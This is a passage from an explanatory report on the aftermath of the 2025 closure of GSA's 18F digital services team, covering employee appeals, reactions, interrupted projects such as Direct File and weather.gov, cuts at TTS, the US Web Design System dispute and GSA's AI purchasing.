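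The appeal was likely to be delayed from the start. Trump had fired the chairwoman of the Merit Systems Protection Board, Cathy Harris, and from April 2025 Henry Kerner was its only member. The board needs at least two members to review the decisions of its administrative judges, and a second, James Woodruff, did not join until October 2025. The judges continued to hear cases, but layoffs across the government sent them many more, according to the board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*.

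By March 2026, judges had certified class appeals by other groups against four agencies, including the Interior and Health departments, according to *MSPB update* (2026). *Department of Commerce probationary employee class action* reports that a class of dismissed Commerce Department workers was certified on 15 April. Their case also concerns a mass dismissal in early 2025, but it raises different questions from 18F's because the workers were still in their probationary or trial periods.

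The appellants' prospects before the full board look less certain. Both members are Republicans, and in 2026 they ruled that civil service protections for immigration judges interfered with the president's constitutional authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*. That ruling was not about layoffs, but some dismissed officials have lost faith in the board. Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, called it "a dead end" and sued in court instead, according to Wagner's *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement* (2026).

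The government has since moved layoff appeals from the MSPB to OPM, but the change doesn't affect the 18F appeal. OPM decides appeals against layoffs announced on or after 2 September 2026, under a rule set out in its *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026). OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that older cases stay with the MSPB under the old procedures.

That exception greatly benefits the 18F staff. Under the new system, employees must prove that the agency broke the rules and that this harmed them, which reverses the burden of proof in *Losure*. They have no right to demand documents from the agency, get a hearing only if OPM finds one necessary, and cannot take the result to court. OPM would also have judged a layoff that the appellants accuse it of helping to cause. Because their case remains under the old system, internal records about who chose 18F for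 closure may still come out.

### The civic-tech response

The civic tech community, people in and around government who use technology to improve public services, overwhelmingly opposed the closure, but most of those who spoke had worked at 18F or alongside it. Young is an appellant who could get her job back. Jaquith works for a nonprofit that used to send agencies to 18F when they needed more help than the nonprofit could give. They describe the work first-hand but had no special knowledge of the decision to close 18F.

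Carter Baxter, who spent almost four years at 18F before joining the Agriculture Department, wrote on LinkedIn that the government would "never be able to attract" the talent again, according to Federal News Network. Jaquith told Moynihan that he and three colleagues had once saved the Defense Department $500 million in a three-day project, but he gave no calculation. He also acknowledged that digital teams "break a bunch of rules to get started" and that the first threats to 18F came mostly from inside government, which fits the early audits.

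Some of the praise came from people with less at stake. Rachel Grossman, a researcher at Amazon, credited 18F's free guides with teaching her to do her job. In Gizmodo's *How 18F transformed government technology and why its elimination matters*, a public administration researcher called 18F's role in digital services "transformational." Their accounts are better evidence of 18F's influence than of its finances or the reasons for its closure.

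Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and helped to start the US Digital Service, criticised DOGE more broadly. In KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees ‘Irresponsible Transformation.’*, she worried that its "very indiscriminate" cuts could hurt people who rely on programmes such as Medicaid. She has long argued that government should depend less on contractors, which is also one of DOGE's stated aims.

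Eaves and Hartley make the clearest case for reform. They found it "perplexing" that the government would dismantle 18F instead of fixing it, though they accept that some of its projects failed and that Login.gov had "uneven success". They think a successor should have some core funding and that agencies should have more of the expertise in-house. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also looked for lessons by starting a series of retrospectives on 18F and the other federal digital teams, described in *Introducing Digital Service Retros*.

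Support for closing 18F came mainly from GSA's leaders, Musk and The Daily Wire, all outside civic tech. Federal News Network took a middle position, describing a "checkered history" of critical audits but judging that 18F had won back some of its clients' trust in the four years or so before the closure.

Jaquith quickly urged states and cities to hire 18F's staff, and thought most of the staff would prefer to stay in public service. A New York State employee wrote on Plasticmind that Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a drive to recruit laid-off federal workers. The investor Mark Cuban told the staff to form a consulting company, offered to put money into it and predicted that DOGE would eventually hire them to fix its mistakes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOGE shuts down General Services Administration technology consulting unit*.

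A year later, many former staff had new jobs in state and local government, civic tech firms, nonprofits and startups, according to 18F's anniversary statement. The group gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many stayed in public service or how many New York hired.

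## What happened to the projects and to technical capacity, including for AI

*Interrupted projects*, a web page by former 18F staff, lists eleven projects that were under way when GSA closed the team. The projects were at very different stages. 18F had just begun testing the first redesign since 2005 of the website for the federal courts' Ninth Circuit. It had spent three months on interviews at the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau but had not finished its recommendations. It was also building a new passport application system and, since October 2024, had been replacing the outage-prone software that tracks unaccompanied migrant children in government care.

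The staff describe these projects as they left them. For Direct File and weather.gov, agency documents help to establish what happened next.

### Direct File

After 18F closed, the IRS kept Direct File open for the rest of the 2025 filing season and had accepted 296,531 returns by 20 April, up from 140,803 in the pilot year, according to the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025). Former 18F staff complain that GSA removed people who supported the service mid-season, but they don't describe any harm to filers. The US Digital Service, outside vendors and the participating states also worked on Direct File, which probably helped keep it running.

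The decision to end Direct File came months later. Trump's 2025 tax law required the Treasury to study alternatives, and Republicans in Congress put $15 million towards the effort, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025). The Treasury announced the suspension in its report of 2 October. An IRS official then told the states that the program would not be available in 2026 and had no future launch date, according to AP's *IRS Direct File won't be available next year*.

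The Treasury cited low use and high cost as its reasons for ending Direct File. It put the cost for the 2025 season at no less than $41 million, or at least $138 per accepted return. Bessent told reporters that "we have better alternatives", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*.

But $138 per return is an average for a service in its second year, and much of the cost of running tax software doesn't depend on how many people use it. At the same total cost, a million returns would have cost $41 each. Use more than doubled in a year, although so did the number of states offering it. The Treasury's preferred alternative is Free File, under which tax software companies let people below an income limit file their federal returns for free. Free File handled about 2.7 million returns for the same tax year, nine times as many as Direct File, at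 little cost to the government. But Free File has existed since 2003, and under 3% of those eligible used it that year.

None of these reasons depends on 18F. The closure may have made Direct File easier to abandon, but the administration would probably have cancelled it even if 18F had stayed open.

### Weather data and environmental permits

The staff losses of early 2025 did more visible damage to weather.gov. The National Weather Service had started work on a new site in 2022, and 18F joined in 2023. Seven weeks before the closure, the agency presented its schedule at the *NWS Partner Engagement Event* (2025). It planned to have a version running alongside the old site by October 2025 and to replace it a year later.

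By 20 March 2025 the agency had taken down the pilot site, beta.weather.gov. In a notice, it attributed the shutdown to "the loss of critical federal staff" and promised to bring the pilot back once the project had enough resources. A commenter copied the notice into *Beta.weather.gov* (2025), a discussion thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The notice did not name 18F, and the Weather Service was also losing its own staff. But the pilot went down within three weeks of 18F's closure, so losing 18F was probably at least part of the cause.

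18F had also been helping improve the National Weather Service's data interface, which lets other companies' software fetch forecasts and warnings automatically. It received 6.9 billion requests in December 2024. Some users build it into apps that alert millions of people, and one energy company uses the warnings to charge home batteries before a storm. The work continued after 18F closed. The Technology Modernization Fund put $12 million into the wider rebuild, and the fund's undated *How the National Weather Service Is Rebuilding* credits the agency with making its weather data three times faster in less than a year. Cutting delays was one of the agency's goals for October 2026.

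The fund's account does not mention 18F or the pilot site. In late September 2026 the National Weather Service home page still appeared to have the old design. The former staff wrote that the closure left the agency "stuck with outdated technology". So far that looks right for the public website but too pessimistic for the data service.

The staff say that the government had to restart work on environmental permitting that it still wanted. 18F was helping the White House's Council on Environmental Quality develop a shared data standard so that agencies could reuse each other's environmental reviews, which can take years and cost millions of dollars. 18F was also prototyping a tool to speed up permit decisions. After the closure, according to the staff, a new executive order cited their work, and the government formed a new team to take it over. Its members had to leave other projects, and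 the council had to bring them up to speed.

The staff do not identify the order, but it may be Trump's memorandum of 15 April 2025 on permitting technology, in which he told the council to set up a Permitting Innovation Center. The claim is plausible because faster permitting was a priority of the administration, but only the staff have described the duplicated work, and they do not estimate its cost.

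### A smaller TTS

The planned cuts went beyond 18F. At the town hall on 6 March 2025, Shedd said TTS would soon be "at least 50% smaller" and warned that even teams whose products were continuing might lose people. A GSA official told FedScoop that TTS should be a smaller team that built only what made sense to build inside government. GSA later credited Shedd with "drastically reducing operating costs", but its announcements gave no headcount, so it is unclear whether TTS reached the target.

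TTS has since had two more directors, both of whom held another senior job at the same time. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, replaced Shedd in February 2026, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. Sam Corcos took over in August, according to Will's *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio* (2026). Corcos, who came into government with DOGE, remained the Treasury's chief information officer and also became acting head of Login.gov and acting deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service. GSA said his experience of running technology at an agency would help TTS. Konkel's *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader* (2026) reported that GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, was leaving by the end of September.

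On 23 September Corcos gave several TTS employees two days to send in a résumé for "potential reassignment" elsewhere in GSA. They could instead resign or, if eligible, retire early, according to Will's *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* (2026). GSA said the reassignments would focus its talent on its highest priorities. The White House had just added to TTS's work by ordering agencies to use Login.gov on their public websites.

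### The dispute over the US Web Design System

The US Web Design System, a kit of website parts that 18F helped create, had lost almost all its staff and contractors by September 2026, according to FedScoop's *A Trump team wants to automate U.S. Web Design System accessibility testing* (2026). At the start of that month, GSA put the project's lead, Anne Petersen, the last member of the old team, on administrative leave. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer* that her replacement, Ryan Parker, came from the Treasury and calls himself an AI engineer. The new team added AI tools to the project's public GitHub page, removed contributors, deleted posts and blocked some people from commenting.

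Most of the argument is about accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a website, for example with software that reads the page aloud. Parker wrote that he wanted to "automate as much accessibility testing as possible". Matt Henry, the system's former engineering lead, told FedScoop that only about 30% of this testing can be reliably automated, because the rest depends on a person's experience of the site. Sheri Byrne-Haber, an accessibility specialist, said that AI alone detects about half of violations.

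Henry's and Byrne-Haber's figures don't contradict each other, because hers is a share of the work and Byrne-Haber's is a share of the faults. Both are experts' estimates, not test results, and both could rise as AI gets better at operating a website as a user would. If the estimates are roughly right, a page could now pass every automated check and still be unusable for a blind person.

Parker also wrote that he wanted to maintain the system's standards, and the phrase "as much as possible" allows for some human testing. His critics had few ways to ask how much human testing he meant, because the team was deleting comments.

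On 29 September dozens of software developers and former officials asked GSA in an open letter to bring back the former leaders and staff, restore the contributors' access and keep "rigorous manual accessibility testing". They warned that a single fault in the shared code could affect thousands of systems, according to FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026). By 1 October some technologists were planning to make their own copy of the code, according to Robles's *Technologists to create ‘trustworthy’ copy of GSA web design system* (2026). Anyone may copy the code because it is public, but GSA still controls the official version, and each agency would have to decide whether to trust a copy that volunteers maintain.

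The design system had already left 18F, so the closure did not cause this dispute. The later cuts at TTS matter more because they left one experienced person in charge of code that thousands of government websites depend on.

### New teams and hiring drives

The administration has also created new technology teams. On 21 August 2025 Trump set up the National Design Studio by executive order, under Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, to improve the design of federal websites and services. On 15 December OPM announced the US Tech Force, which was to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Individual agencies have been hiring too. In November 2026 the Treasury's Common Services Center was recruiting IT staff, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026).

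The Tech Force aimed to recruit 1,000 people, about eleven times the size of 18F. Each member joins one agency and works for its managers, which could give agencies some of the in-house expertise that Eaves and Hartley wanted them to have. 18F, by contrast, was a ready-made team that an agency could hire for a single project.

The Design Studio overlaps with 18F's work on websites. Neither programme exists mainly to help officials write software contracts and supervise vendors, so the new teams replace some of 18F's labour but probably not its procurement advice.

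### AI at GSA

In early February 2025, almost four weeks before GSA closed 18F, Shedd presented AI to TTS staff as a way to run a smaller government. 404 Media, which obtained a recording, quoted him in *Things Are Going to Get Intense* as saying that cutting the workforce created a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". WIRED reported the plan as an "AI-first" strategy. Shedd wanted to offer every agency "AI coding agents", programs that write software, and to collect government contracts in one place for analysis. 404 Media wrote that the agents would learn partly from those contracts, but in the remarks it quotes, Shedd describes the agents and the contract collection as separate projects.

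An employee who spoke anonymously to 404 Media objected that AI-written code could contain security holes, either by accident or because an attacker had exploited the AI. AI coding tools have since become much more capable and common, but the objection is still a good reason to have engineers review the code these tools produce. In September 2026, one contributor to the design system raised a similar worry about its new AI-written code.

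Since then, GSA has mostly provided access to commercial AI. It gave its own employees a chatbot, GSAi, in March 2025, about a week after closing 18F. In August it opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. Its OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole government, and in one deal OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency.

A more recent OneGov deal covers AI agents from the company CORAS that prepare reports and carry out routine office tasks. GSA announced discounts of 80% on one product line and 40% on another until 30 September 2027. It also said agencies could build their own applications on the platform in days, compared with six to twelve months by traditional methods, but did not cite a trial.

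18F appears to have done little AI work. None of the eleven interrupted projects is described as an AI project, though the list is partial. When 18F closed, the government lost people who knew how to define a software project, test it with users and supervise a vendor. It does not seem to have lost a specialist AI team, because AI advice was the responsibility of the Centers of Excellence, which Shedd kept.

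### Whether agencies need their own experts to buy AI

Those skills matter for AI because a product that works well in general may not suit a particular agency's job. Before buying, officials have to specify what the tool should do and which mistakes would be serious. They then need to test it on the agency's own cases, and again when the vendor changes the underlying model. Contractors can do some of this, but they have a conflict of interest if they also sell AI.

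When GSA announced the CORAS deal, it promised that a person would approve every result. This protects an agency only if that person can recognise a bad result. The agency also needs to know whether the product is worth keeping when the 80% discount ends, because the price would then be five times as high.

Shedd accepted part of this argument. He told TTS staff that connecting Login.gov to other agencies' records was a job for "an internal technology team" and that GSA could not bring in a third party to do it.

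GSA, however, maintains that a smaller team can concentrate on the few things government should build and buy the rest. In August 2025 Nextgov/FCW reported that Barbaccia said the administration hoped AI could mitigate its staffing losses. The case for this approach is reasonable. A commercial vendor spreads the cost of development over many customers, and GSA's FedRAMP programme reviews the security of cloud products so that each agency doesn't have to start from nothing. Engineers with good AI tools can also do more than they could in 2025. An agency that wants a chatbot to help draft memos probably doesn't need a team like 18F.

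The case is weaker for a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit. A security review is not designed to find that tool's mistakes, which often depend on the agency's own rules and records. AI can do a growing share of the testing, but officials still have to decide what counts as a correct answer and need enough technical knowledge to tell whether the test measured it.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) offers a comparison, although 18F's closure did not cause its problems. HUD cut its workforce by 29% in 2025 and ended 144 contracts, about 27 of them for IT, according to *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (FedScoop, 2026), an article on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. One public housing agency waited three months for its new director to get access to the system that pays out federal money, partly because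 the agency struggled to find a HUD employee who could grant access. The agency used its reserves to cover salaries and could not pay some contractors.

Almost all of the 20 outside organisations that responded to the GAO reported delays, disruption or reduced services. HUD did not answer the GAO's questions, so the findings on services rely heavily on the organisations affected. The failures were also in routine support, which was not the kind of work 18F did. Still, they suggest that an agency that cuts technical staff quickly can lose knowledge it needs every day, even while it buys new technology. HUD is adopting an AI-powered grants platform from the software company Palantir, and the GAO concluded that it was too soon to assess whether this and HUD's other new projects were effective.
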